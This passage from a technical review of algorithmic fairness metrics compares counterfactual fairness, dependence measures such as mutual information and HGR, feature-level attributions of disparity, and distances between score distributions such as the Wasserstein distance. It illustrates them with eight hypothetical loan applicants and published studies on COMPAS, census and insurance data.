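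Black and colleagues also applied FlipTest's matched pairs to scores when they repeated the law-school experiment. The distributions of predicted grades resembled those from the causal model. When they split the predictions at the median grade to make decisions, 835 black applicants did worse than their matched counterparts, compared with 811 using the causal model, and none did better with either method. This agreement is encouraging, but the causal model in that experiment has no common causes of race and grades. Where such causes exist, FlipTest would include spurious differences that a test of counterfactual fairness leaves out.

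### Causal models that the data cannot verify

The main obstacle to counterfactual fairness is the need for a causal model. An auditor who can run the lender's formula knows how features produce a score, but has to assume how group membership affects the features. If membership of group B had no effect on x1 after all, the data on the eight applicants could be the same, but every counterfactual score would equal the actual one and the formula would be counterfactually fair.

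More data would not show which causal equations are correct, because nobody can observe the same person in two groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same observations, even if researchers could experiment on every variable. Average effects along causal paths require weaker assumptions, and Zhang and Bareinboim show how to calculate them from observational data if there are no unrecorded common causes. But their standard model is compatible with any observed distribution, so the data alone can never refute it.

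Studies of COMPAS show how much the results depend on the choice of causal diagram. Rho and colleagues derived a diagram from the data using an algorithm and some prior assumptions. It contained no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS satisfied counterfactual fairness by assumption. African-American defendants were still about 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. The researchers attributed the whole gap to spurious paths, which they nevertheless considered unfair. Plecko and Bareinboim assumed a diagram with an arrow from race to the score and no unrecorded common causes. They compared white with non-white defendants and found a significant direct effect of race. However, COMPAS uses many factors that the public data omit, and any influence of race through those factors would appear as a direct effect in their analysis.

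What it means to change someone's race or sex is also unclear. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that one must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes a world close to the actual one. A woman's male counterpart might have had a different education, or only a different name on the application form. Kusner and colleagues reply that such a change is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can test, such as by randomising the names on job applications.

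They also defend using untestable equations. The assumptions in a causal model are explicit, and others can revise them when new evidence contradicts them. Measures that avoid counterfactuals can constrain only average effects, which may be zero even if a predictive model strongly favours half of a group and strongly disfavours the other half. Anyone who claims that this is not happening is also making a counterfactual claim. This argument is a good reason to ask counterfactual questions, but it does not make any particular answer more reliable.

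Rho and colleagues take a more cautious approach, calculating the range of effects compatible with the data and a given diagram. For race, the 95 per cent interval for the spurious effect was narrow, from 0.23 to 0.28. For age, it ran from −0.26 to 0.32, so the data did not determine whether the effect was positive or negative.

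## Measures of statistical dependence between score and group

A score is statistically independent of group if knowing a person's score gives no information about their group. Measures of dependence use a single number to express how far a model's scores depart from independence. Ghosh and colleagues mark this family "yes" for continuous output and "no" for feature-level explanation, but give no separate reason for the "no".

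### Mutual information and the HGR coefficient

*Mutual information* measures how much a score reduces uncertainty about group:

$$I(S;G)=\sum_{g}\sum_{s}P(s,g)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,g)}{P(s)\,P(g)}.$$

The fraction compares how often score s and group g occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For continuous scores, densities replace the probabilities of scores and an integral replaces the sum over s. The result is in bits and is zero if score and group are independent. With two equally large groups, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the score always identifies the group.

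The *HGR coefficient*, named after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, extends ordinary correlation. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so HGR first transforms both variables with whatever functions make their correlation highest:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(S,G)=\sup_{f,h}\;\rho\bigl(f(S),h(G)\bigr),$$

where ρ is the ordinary correlation. HGR is 0 exactly when score and group are independent, and 1 when some transformation of the score matches some transformation of the group for everyone. With only two groups, transforming the group merely relabels it. The best transformation of the score is then the share of group A among people with that score.

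For the eight loan applicants at a threshold of 55, the mutual information between decision and group is 0.049 bits and the HGR is 0.26. At a threshold of 70, where the selection rates are equal, both measures are zero. Neither measure requires a threshold, because both definitions allow S to take any number of values.

### Age and other continuous protected attributes

G can also take any number of values. Ghosh and colleagues point out that conventional metrics require discrete groups, and their own QDD also compares one group with another. To check whether a model disadvantages people by age, an auditor using these metrics would have to divide age into bands, and the result would depend on the bands chosen. Dependence measures can use age directly. According to *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025), most fairness measures for continuous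 attributes work this way.

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, show why ordinary correlation is not enough to measure dependence. They simulated a household insurer that predicts costs from the number of rooms, the floor area and the age of the building. Floor area depended on the policyholder's age, but the relationship was curved and the two had no linear correlation. A standard neural network's predictions clearly varied with the policyholder's age, although their correlation with it was close to zero. Networks trained with a penalty on dependence predicted about 226 euros at almost every age, but their mean squared error was about 10 per cent higher.

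*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) also accepts continuous attributes, but its constraint requires only that the attribute have no linear influence on the relevant statistics. The constraint could therefore miss the insurer's curve, and Buyl et al. describe it as a weaker form of fairness.

Grari and colleagues apply HGR to prediction errors as well as predictions. If young drivers make more claims, premiums based on predictions independent of age overcharge older drivers and undercharge younger ones. Requiring only the errors to be independent of age lets premiums reflect actual costs.

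They then tested the penalty on predictions in three real datasets. Each cell below gives the value for a standard network, then for one trained with their HGR penalty. The last column is the average distance between each bin's mean prediction and the overall mean, with people split into 50 equal bins by protected attribute.

| Prediction and protected attribute | Squared error | HGR, neural estimate | HGR, kernel estimate | Average gap over 50 bins |
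|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child poverty in census tracts; share of women | 0.274, 0.526 | 0.212, 0.057 | 0.181, 0.046 | 0.059, 0.008 |
| Motor insurance claims; driver's age | 0.945, 0.971 | 0.201, 0.072 | 0.175, 0.058 | 0.008, 0.002 |
| Violent crime in communities; share of an ethnic group | 0.384, 0.781 | 0.732, 0.356 | 0.525, 0.097 | 0.353, 0.039 |

In the motor insurance data, the penalty removed almost two-thirds of the dependence and increased the error by 3 per cent. In the other two datasets, it roughly doubled the error. For the crime data, which cover only 1,994 communities, the two estimates of the remaining dependence differ by a factor of almost four.

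A single coefficient also does not show who is affected. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) objects that HGR measures overall dependence without identifying the disadvantaged groups, which matters under laws that protect specific groups. An insurer with an HGR of 0.2 for age could be overcharging the young, the old or people in their forties, and the 50 bin averages would show which.

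### When every score is different

The definitions assume known probabilities, but an auditor has to estimate them from a sample. All eight loan applicants have different scores, so each score occurs in only one group in this sample. Under a naive estimate, a score of 80 always means group A and 75 always means group B. This gives a mutual information of 1 bit and an HGR of 1, the highest possible values, even though the two groups' scores alternate along the scale.

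These values would be the same for any split of the eight people into two groups of four, because they show only that no two people share a score. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, describe the same problem for continuous attributes. If everyone has a different age, a function can map each age to that person's score, and its output correlates perfectly with the score even if age and score are unrelated.

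Binning the scores avoids the problem but makes the result depend on the bins.

| Treatment of the eight scores | Mutual information (bits) | HGR |
|---|---|---|
| No bins | 1 | 1 |
| Four bins of two people each | 0 | 0 |
| Two bins, divided at 55 | 0.049 | 0.26 |
| Two bins, divided at 70 | 0 | 0 |

With four bins, each bin contains one person from each group, so the measured dependence is zero even though the member of group A has the higher score in every bin.

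The alternative is smoothing, which restricts the functions that HGR may use. If f must be a straight line, HGR for the eight applicants is 0.18. If f can be a polynomial of degree seven, it can pass through any eight points, and HGR is 1 again. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, let the user choose the degree. They prove that the estimate never falls as the degree rises, and find little gain beyond about degree three on three benchmark datasets.

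They also compared their method with the neural networks that Grari and colleagues use to find the best transformations. On simulated data in the shape of a circle, the networks overestimated the dependence, and the transformations they learned worked poorly on new data from the same source. Results also varied with the random seed. Grari and colleagues had treated the highest estimate as the most accurate, because restricting the functions can only lower the coefficient. That is true within a sample, but the sample's coefficient can itself be far too high.

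The same difficulty affects models trained to limit HGR. On the communities data, Giuliani and Lombardi set a limit of 0.3. With their polynomial estimate, HGR was 0.28 on the training data and 0.37 on new data. With the neural estimate, it was 0.30 and 0.46. On the much larger census data, results on training and new data differed by no more than 0.01.

When the groups are discrete, an auditor can avoid both bins and smoothing by using cumulative distributions. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) proposes the *Cramér–von Mises index*, which places a threshold at each score and measures the share of variance in the resulting decisions that group membership explains. It is 0 if score and group are independent and 1 if the group determines the score. For the eight applicants, the index is 0.048. Assigning them to groups at random would give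 0.14 on average, so the sample contains no evidence of dependence. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* applies a related statistic to prediction errors in its permutation test.

### Dependence and the size of a gap

A score can depend strongly on group even when the disparity is trivial. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a lender charges everyone in group A 8 per cent interest and everyone in group B 8.1 per cent. The rate identifies the group perfectly, so mutual information is 1 bit and HGR is 1. Neither value would change if the lender charged group B 14 per cent instead. An auditor who wants to know how much the disparity costs borrowers needs another measure.

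Giuliani and colleagues criticise HGR on these grounds and propose *Generalized Disparate Impact*, or GeDI, which measures how well a chosen function of the protected attribute predicts the score. In the simplest version, the function is a straight line and

$$\mathrm{GeDI}=\left|\frac{\operatorname{cov}(Z,S)}{\operatorname{var}(Z)}\right|,$$

where Z is the protected attribute. This is the slope of the line, so for age it gives the change in score per year. For two groups coded 0 and 1, it equals the gap in mean score, which is 7.5 points for the loan applicants. A straight line would miss the household insurer's curve, so users can add squares, cubes or other functions of age. They then have to decide which kinds of dependence matter, whereas HGR in principle covers every kind.

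### Why score attributions do not add up to dependence

Subtracting one group's average Shapley values from the other's divides the gap in mean scores exactly among the features. Mutual information and HGR respond to any difference between the groups' score distributions, including differences that leave the means equal.

Suppose a score is x1 + x2 and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In group A the two features always match, and in group B they always differ. Members of group A therefore score 0 or 2, and members of group B always score 1. The score identifies the group, but its average is 1 in both groups, and neither feature alone predicts group. Each feature's Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups, so comparing them feature by feature would not reveal the dependence between score and group.

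A score can also be independent of group when its feature attributions are not. If x1 and x2 are both 1 in group A and 0 in group B, a score of x1 − x2 is 0 for everyone, but each feature's Shapley values reveal the group. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that, in general, independence of score and group neither implies nor follows from independence of group and each feature's attributions.

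These examples rule out one method of explanation, but others remain. For HGR, an auditor can find the best transformation f, keep it fixed, and explain f(S) instead of S. With two groups that make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the population, and f scaled to have a variance of 1,

$$\mathrm{HGR}=\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}\;\bigl(E[f(S)\mid A]-E[f(S)\mid B]\bigr).$$

This is again a difference between averages, so the Shapley values of f(S) divide it exactly. For decisions at a threshold of 55, the HGR is 0.258, of which 0.226 is attributed to x1 and 0.032 to x2. However, f is the best transformation only for the current model. If a developer removed a feature, another transformation might reveal the group better, so these amounts do not predict the HGR of the new model. With continuous scores, f also has to be smooth or binned, because the spliced applicants in a Shapley calculation have scores that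 nobody in the data received.

The simplest GeDI can be divided in the same way. A score equals a constant plus its Shapley values, so its slope against age is the sum of their slopes. An auditor could report how many points per year of age each feature contributes, without forming age groups.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information can also be attributed exactly to features. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, define disparity as the mutual information between group and decision, I(G;D), and propose two ways to divide it.

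The *interventional* measure requires access to the model. For each subset of features, it replaces the other features with constants, such as their averages, and computes the mutual information between group and the resulting decision. It then applies the Shapley formula to these values to get each feature's contribution. The contributions sum to I(G;D), the mutual information between group and the model's original decision, by the efficiency property of Shapley values.

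Their *potential contribution* needs only records of features and decisions. It is intended for processes such as university admissions, where people adjust an algorithm's output and nobody can rerun the process with different inputs. It relies on *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that a decision D and a feature X jointly contain about group into four parts:

$$I(G;(D,X))=\mathrm{Uni}(D)+\mathrm{Uni}(X)+\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Syn}.$$

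Unique information, Uni, is available from only one of the two. Redundant information, Red, is available from either. Synergistic information, Syn, appears only when one knows both, as with the two features that match in group A and differ in group B. To calculate the decision's unique information, Dutta and colleagues consider every joint distribution Q that preserves the observed relationship between group and decision and between group and feature:

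$$\mathrm{Uni}(D)=\min_{Q}\,I_Q(G;D\mid X),\qquad \mathrm{Red}=I(G;D)-\mathrm{Uni}(D).$$

The term inside the minimum is the information the decision adds about group once the feature is known. Dutta and colleagues compute the redundant information for every subset of features and again apply the Shapley formula.

They compare the two measures on three small examples. G is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U, which stands for ability, is an independent coin flip. Amounts are in bits and are given first for x1, then for x2.

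| Features | Output | Disparity | Interventional | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = G + U, x2 = G + U | x1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x1 = G + U, x2 = U | x1 − x2 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| x1 = G, x2 = U | 1 if x1 and x2 differ | 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

In the first row, the features are identical but the model uses only x1. The interventional measure correctly describes the model, but an admissions office that dropped x1 and retrained on x2 would reproduce the disparity. Potential contributions reveal this risk because they credit both features.

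In the second row, x2 carries no information about group but receives a quarter of the disparity, because subtracting it removes the ability component and reveals the group. In the third row, the model admits able members of one group and less able members of the other. The selection rates are equal, so potential contributions detect nothing, but the interventional measure shows two opposing effects.

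Potential contributions add up to the whole disparity only if the features account for all the information the decision contains about group. Any remainder must have come from something other than the features, such as a human reviewer who knew the applicants' sex. The remainder is useful to an auditor because methods that explain a model's output cannot detect a disparity added afterwards.

The methods give very different results when applied to the loan decisions at a threshold of 55. The first row uses the same splicing as the earlier attributions of selection-rate gaps.

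| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, other features drawn from all applicants | 0.0423 | 0.0065 | 0.0488 |
| Interventional, other features set to their averages | −0.0202 | 0.0690 | 0.0488 |
| Potential contribution | 0.0244 | 0.0244 | 0.0488 |

Drawing values from all applicants attributes about 87 per cent of the total to x1, close to its share of the selection-rate gap. Setting features to their averages reverses the ranking. With x1 fixed at its average of 3.375, every applicant except B1 clears the threshold, and this one rejection makes x2 look more revealing than the actual decisions are. Splicing therefore seems safer when decisions depend on a threshold.

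Potential contributions give x2 half of the disparity for another reason. They are defined by how the feature relates to group and how the decision relates to group, but not by how the feature relates to the decision. A feature that reveals group membership can therefore be assigned part of the disparity even if it was never an input to the decision. Dutta and colleagues call the contributions "potential" because observation alone cannot show whether changing a feature would change the disparity. An auditor who can run the model has little reason to rely on them.

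In their case study, Dutta and colleagues simulate 10,000 applicants to a graduate programme, with scores for grades, an entrance exam and reference letters. The exam score is gender plus ability, and the letters score is ability alone. The method still attributes part of the disparity to the letters, because someone who knows both scores can subtract one from the other and recover the gender. The method works only for discrete variables, and Dutta and colleagues leave continuous ones to future work. If the scores were binned, the results would depend on the choice of bins.

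The "no" in the comparison is too strong, because exact attributions of mutual information existed in the year FairCanary appeared. These attributions require discrete output or an estimate that smooths the scores, and they do not show which group a feature favours, because mutual information has no direction.

### Measuring the data and the protected attribute

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, had already combined Shapley values with information about group, but to assess training data before anyone builds a model. They argue that mutual information between a feature and group is unsuitable by itself because it penalises features unrelated to the outcome. Their *discrimination coefficient* for a set of features multiplies three quantities: the information about the outcome label that the features share with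 group, the mutual information between the features and group, and that mutual information among people with the same label.

They applied it to 5,334 COMPAS records of African-American and white defendants, alongside a similar coefficient for accuracy.

| Feature | Discrimination (millionths) | Accuracy (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.09 | 1.79 |
| Prior offences | 5.05 | 3.61 |
| Length of stay | 2.31 | 1.83 |
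| Sex | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 1.39 | 0.17 |

Retraining a classifier without age or without prior offences reduced its bias most, as expected from the coefficients. But prior offences are also the most useful feature for prediction, so removing them makes predictions worse. The amounts assigned to the features sum exactly to a product of three information measures, but this product has no natural interpretation as a disparity, so a lender could not use the amounts to work out how much of a gap comes from income.

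Bénesse and colleagues instead divide the influence of the protected attribute itself. One version of their index measures all influence associated with the attribute, and another measures only what remains once the other features are known. On the Adult data, the two versions differed considerably for sex, which means much of its influence on predicted income came through other features. The indices do not identify those features.

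## Distances between the groups' score distributions

Mutual information is the same whether a lender charges two groups interest rates of 8 and 8.1 per cent or 8 and 14 per cent. To measure the size of the disparity, an auditor can instead use the distance between the groups' score distributions. Ghosh and colleagues say this family of metrics supports both continuous output and feature-level explanation, and list the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance as members. Fairness researchers also use total variation and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, as in *Fairness Through Matching* (2025).

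In the table, a(s) and b(s) are the shares of groups A and B that score exactly s, m(s) is the average of the two shares, and $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the groups' cumulative distributions. The values in the last column are computed directly from the eight applicants' scores, without bins or smoothing.

| Distance | Formula | Possible values | Eight applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $\sum_s a(s)\log_2\frac{a(s)}{b(s)}$ | 0 to infinity | Infinite |
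| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(a,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(b,m)$ | 0 to 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_s\lvert a(s)-b(s)\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | $\max_t\lvert F_A(t)-F_B(t)\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein-1 | Least average movement of scores that makes the groups equal | 0 to the length of the score range | 7.5 points |

### What each value tells an auditor

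The KL divergence is infinite because A1 scored 40 and nobody in group B did, which makes the formula divide by zero. One such person makes it infinite, however similar the groups are otherwise. The divergence also depends on which group comes first, so Gibbs and Su (2002) do not count it as a true metric in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the division by zero by comparing each group's distribution with the average of the two. Its value here is 1 bit, the maximum, which means that the groups have no scores in common. When the groups are the same size, this divergence equals the mutual information between score and group, which was also 1 bit for the raw scores. It could therefore be classed equally well as a measure of dependence, although that family has a "no" for explanations and distances between distributions are the only family with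 a "yes".

Total variation is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. According to *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), a value of 0.1 means that two distributions differ by at most 10 per cent on any event. Total variation is also the smallest share of people whose scores would have to change to make the distributions equal. In this example, everyone's score would have to change, but the event that separates the groups is "the score is 40, 60, 80 or 90", and no lender would approve only the applicants with those scores.

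The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares the groups only by the share of each that scores above a given threshold. Its value of 0.25 means that no shared threshold makes the selection rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance of 7.5 means group B's scores would have to move by 7.5 points on average to match group A's distribution.

The first three distances compare the groups score by score, so with continuous scores they need bins or smoothing, as mutual information does. With two bins split at 55, the KL divergence is 0.19 bits from A to B and 0.21 from B to A, and total variation is 0.25. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances need no bins because they use cumulative distributions. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) uses the Wasserstein distance partly because two samples of continuous scores typically share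 no values.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared the measures' estimation errors in *Retiring ΔDP*. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for the Wasserstein distance, where N is the number of people, and more slowly, in proportion to $N^{-4/5}$, for total variation with smoothed distributions. In their simulations, the Wasserstein distance had the lowest relative error and mutual information had the highest.

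Small samples inflate all of these distances, as they do ABROCA. The eight applicants' Wasserstein distance of 7.5 points is the smallest possible for any division of their scores into two groups of four, and the average over all such divisions is 15.6. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.25 is also the smallest possible. Neither distance is evidence of a disparity beyond these eight people.

### From quantiles to thresholds

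The Wasserstein-1 distance is the solution to a transport problem. One pairs the scores in group A with the scores in group B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

$$W_1=\min_{\text{pairings}}E\,\lvert S_A-S_B\rvert.$$

For scores on a line, the best pairing matches people by rank. Pairing A1 (40) with B1 (30) and A2 (60) with B2 (50) costs 10 + 10 = 20 points. Swapping the partners costs 10 + 30 = 40. Undoing a swap of this kind never raises the cost, so the lowest score in one group goes with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. If $Q_g(p)$ is the score below which a share p of group g falls, this gives

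$$W_1=\int_0^1\lvert Q_A(p)-Q_B(p)\rvert\,dp.$$

The four pairs of applicants differ by 10, 10, 5 and 5 points, which average 7.5.

The same distance can be calculated from thresholds. A2 and B2 differ by 10 points because thresholds along 10 points of the scale separate them, approving A2 and refusing B2. The difference within a pair is therefore the length of the scale on which a threshold separates the pair. Now fix a threshold t instead. In group A, the people at or below t are those with ranks up to $F_A(t)$, and in group B those with ranks up to $F_B(t)$. The threshold separates the pairs whose ranks lie between these two numbers, and their share is $\lvert F_A(t)-F_B(t)\rvert$. Adding up the separations pair by pair or threshold by threshold must give the same total, so

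$$\int_0^1\lvert Q_A(p)-Q_B(p)\rvert\,dp=\int\lvert F_A(t)-F_B(t)\rvert\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is the selection-rate gap added up over all thresholds. For the eight applicants, a gap of 0.25 over 30 points of the scale again gives 7.5. On a graph of the two cumulative curves, both integrals equal the area between the curves, one adding it up in horizontal strips and the other in vertical strips. The length of a horizontal strip is how far a lender would have to shift one group's threshold to equalise the selection rates at that point.

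Jiang and colleagues prove this identity for scores between 0 and 1 and add a third interpretation. The distance equals the expected share of decisions in group A that would change at a randomly chosen threshold if group A's scores moved to match group B's. The applicants' scores cover 60 points, so the share is 7.5 / 60 = 0.125, the same as their equally weighted average gap.

A Wasserstein distance of zero therefore requires equal selection rates at every threshold, a condition that Jiang and colleagues call *strong demographic parity*. If a model's only outputs are 0 and 1, the distance is the ordinary gap in selection rates, so the Wasserstein distance extends demographic parity to continuous scores. Such a metric is useful when no threshold has been set. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), all four of whom worked at the lender Discover, report in *Wasserstein-based fairness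 interpretability framework for machine learning models* that financial institutions assess a score for bias before anyone has chosen a threshold.

The Wasserstein-2 distance squares each movement before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large movements more weight. It is 7.9 points for the applicants. It is still in score units, but unlike the Wasserstein-1 distance, it does not equal the selection-rate gap added up over thresholds. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, single out the Wasserstein-1 distance because of this link with demographic parity.

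### Positive, negative and net disparity

Like the average rate gap, the Wasserstein distance can be split by which group is ahead. Miroshnikov and colleagues divide it into a *positive part*, from the ranks at which the non-protected group has the better score, and a *negative part*, from the ranks at which the protected group does. Splitting the thresholds by which group they favour gives the same two amounts. The two parts add up to the distance, and the positive part minus the negative part is the *net disparity*, which equals the difference between the groups' mean scores.

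If group B is the protected group, the distance has a positive part of 7.5 and a negative part of 0, because group A is ahead at every rank. The distance then equals the difference in means, 67.5 − 60. If instead one group scores 40 and 60 and the other scores 30 and 70, both means are 50, but the distance is 10, with 5 points in each direction. A lending threshold of 35 would favour the first group, and one of 65 would favour the second.

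This can happen with models trained to equalise means. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict employment from US census survey data and compared men with women. One network had no correction, one had a penalty on the gap, and one was trained against a second network built to predict each person's sex from the first network's prediction. All values except accuracy are in percentage points of predicted probability.

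| Network | Difference in means | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.73 | 7.12 | 81.8% |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.39 | 3.30 | 81.6% |
| Trained against a second network | 0.82 | 0.97 | 77.7% |

The penalty removed 94 per cent of the difference in means but only 54 per cent of the Wasserstein distance. It was the better of the two corrections by the first measure and clearly the worse by the second, although it reduced accuracy far less than the other correction did. This contrast does not always appear; when the same researchers predicted income, the penalty reduced both measures of the gap between men and women from 7.97 to 1.60.

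### Distances among people with the same outcome

An auditor can restrict the distance, like the average rate gap, to people who share an outcome label or a value of a legitimate factor. If $Q_{g,y}$ is the quantile function of group g among people with label y, the distance is

$$W_1^{(y)}=\int_0^1\lvert Q_{A,y}(p)-Q_{B,y}(p)\rvert\,dp.$$

Miroshnikov and colleagues combine such distances into one number, using weights that add up to 1. When there are several groups, they compare each with a reference group. The table gives the separate distances for the loan applicants, in score points.

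| People compared | Distance | Group A ahead | Group B ahead | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Label 1 (repaid) | 10.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Label 0 (defaulted) | 22.5 | 5 | 17.5 | −12.5 |
| x1 of 3 or more | 8.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | −3.3 |

The distance between the groups is larger within each label than for all applicants together. Group A is ahead among repayers and group B among defaulters, so the differences partly cancel when the labels are pooled. Separate rows are more useful to an auditor than a weighted total, such as the 16.7 points for equalized odds with equal weights, because the total does not show that the two labels favour different groups.

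### Four properties of a good distance

Miroshnikov and colleagues say the distance should be *continuous*, meaning that a slight change in the scores changes it only slightly. It should also change when the scores are rescaled with an increasing function other than a simple shift. Ghosh and colleagues adopt both properties and add that the distance should be in the units of the score and should be zero only if the two distributions are identical. The last row of the table is included for comparison.

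| Measure | Score units | Zero only if identical | Continuous | Responds to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | No | Yes | No | No |
| Total variation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wasserstein-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference in means | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The interest rates of 8 and 8.1 per cent show why continuity matters. With everyone in one group paying 8 and everyone in the other 8.1, the KL divergence is infinite and the Jensen–Shannon, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are at their maximum. These values stay the same as the second rate approaches 8, then drop to zero when the rates are equal. The Wasserstein distance equals the gap between the rates, here 0.1 percentage points, so it shrinks as they get closer. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training generative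 models, made the same argument with two distributions on parallel lines, where only the Wasserstein distance tends to zero as the lines approach each other.

This failure of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends on many people sharing a score. If one group's scores are spread smoothly, without dense clusters, a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance too. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) uses this link in its proofs, and *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) concludes from its bounds that the two distances are rather similar as measures of fairness. An auditor of a finely graded credit score therefore has less reason to reject the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance than the table suggests, particularly if the worst threshold matters more than the average one.

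The four properties are not fully independent. The first largely implies the fourth, because any measure in score units has to change when the units change. The second rules out the difference in means but none of the five distances. The case for the Wasserstein distance therefore depends mainly on continuity and on the disputed claim that a fairness measure should respond to rescaling.

### The dispute over rescaling

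Becker and colleagues want a measure of disparity that stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. For example, the output of a logistic regression can be a probability or log-odds. Both versions rank people identically and would probably lead to the same treatment, so Becker and colleagues argue that the measured disparity should be the same for both. They also warn that a firm could otherwise lower its measured disparity by stretching the parts of its scale where the groups are similar and shrinking the parts where they differ.

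The loan applicants show how well this would work. Suppose the lender converts their scores as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 40, 60, 80, 90 | 30, 50, 75, 85 |
| Rescaled scores | 31, 52, 73, 90 | 30, 51, 72, 89 |

Everyone keeps the same rank and the scale still runs from 30 to 90, but the Wasserstein distance falls from 7.5 points to 1. Dividing the distance by the score range does not prevent this drop, because the range is unchanged. Becker and colleagues' average gap, weighted by people, stays at 0.125.

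Whether the lender has hidden a disparity depends on how it uses the scores. If it approves the top half of applicants, it approves the same four people as before, so the fall in the distance is spurious. If it calculates interest rates from the score with a fixed formula, A2 and B2 now pay almost the same rate, and the disparity in price has shrunk. If it adjusts the formula so that everyone pays the same rate as before, the disparity in price remains, and the auditor should measure the distance between the groups' interest rates instead.

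The Wasserstein distance in its original units suits outputs that are themselves amounts, such as prices, salaries and credit limits. A measure based on ranks suits scores that are used to rank people, or that an agency sells to customers who each choose their own threshold. Becker and colleagues mention risk-based pricing as one reason to measure scores, but their rank-based version is poorly suited to that use because, like mutual information, it ignores the size of the price difference.

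Han and colleagues also require invariance, because a change of scale should not change how unfair a model is. They propose both total variation and the Wasserstein distance, but only total variation meets this requirement. Their version of total variation omits the factor of one half, so it runs from 0 to 2. Total variation is invariant because it does not depend on the order of the scores, which makes it a poor substitute where rank matters. It is the same when everyone in one group scores 50 and everyone in the other scores 51 as when the two groups score 10 and 90.

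By 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Franks and Miroshnikov accept that an invariant measure may be preferable for disparities in rank order, and they place both versions in one general formula:

$$\int c\bigl(F_A(t),F_B(t)\bigr)\,\mu(dt).$$

μ is the weight on each threshold, and c is the penalty for a difference between the groups at that threshold. If c is the absolute difference, equal weights on a scale from 0 to 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and weights that follow the population's score distribution give the version of Becker and colleagues. Squaring the difference penalises large gaps more heavily. Using the difference between logarithms instead gives an averaged version of the four-fifths rule's ratio.

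Franks and Miroshnikov also correct Becker and colleagues' shortcut for calculating the rank-based measure. The shortcut replaces each score with the share of the population at or below it, then takes the Wasserstein distance. This works for continuous scores but can fail when people share a score. Suppose two groups are equally large, everyone in one scores 0, and the other is split evenly between 0 and 1. The correct value, the average gap weighted by people, is 0.375, but the shortcut gives 0.125. Using the share *strictly* below each score gives the right answer. The correction matters for scores with few values, such as the ten-point COMPAS scale.

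### Real differences and errors

A distance between the scores of all members of two groups uses no outcome labels, so it cannot show whether a gap reflects a real difference in repayment or a mistake by the model. Suppose the lender had a perfect score that gave 90 to everyone who would repay and 30 to everyone who would default. Three quarters of group A and half of group B repaid, so the Wasserstein distance would be 0.25 × 60 = 15 points. That is twice the distance for the lender's actual formula, which makes mistakes. An auditor who preferred the smaller distance would therefore choose the less accurate score.

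Forcing the distance to zero limits how accurate a model can be in such cases. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* derives a lower bound on the errors of any model that gives the groups the same score distribution when the best predictions for them differ. In the example, the average errors in the two groups would have to add up to at least 15 points, so at least one group would have an average error of 7.5 or more.

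Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that disparities measured without labels only approximate the actual discrimination, and recommend using label-based metrics as well. The perfect score would have a distance of zero within each label, because all repayers score 90 and all defaulters 30. But distances within a label lack the fifth property that Ghosh and colleagues list, which is that a model that preserves the biases in its data should not satisfy the metric. If group B defaulted more often because lenders had charged it higher rates, a score that reproduced those defaults exactly would pass.

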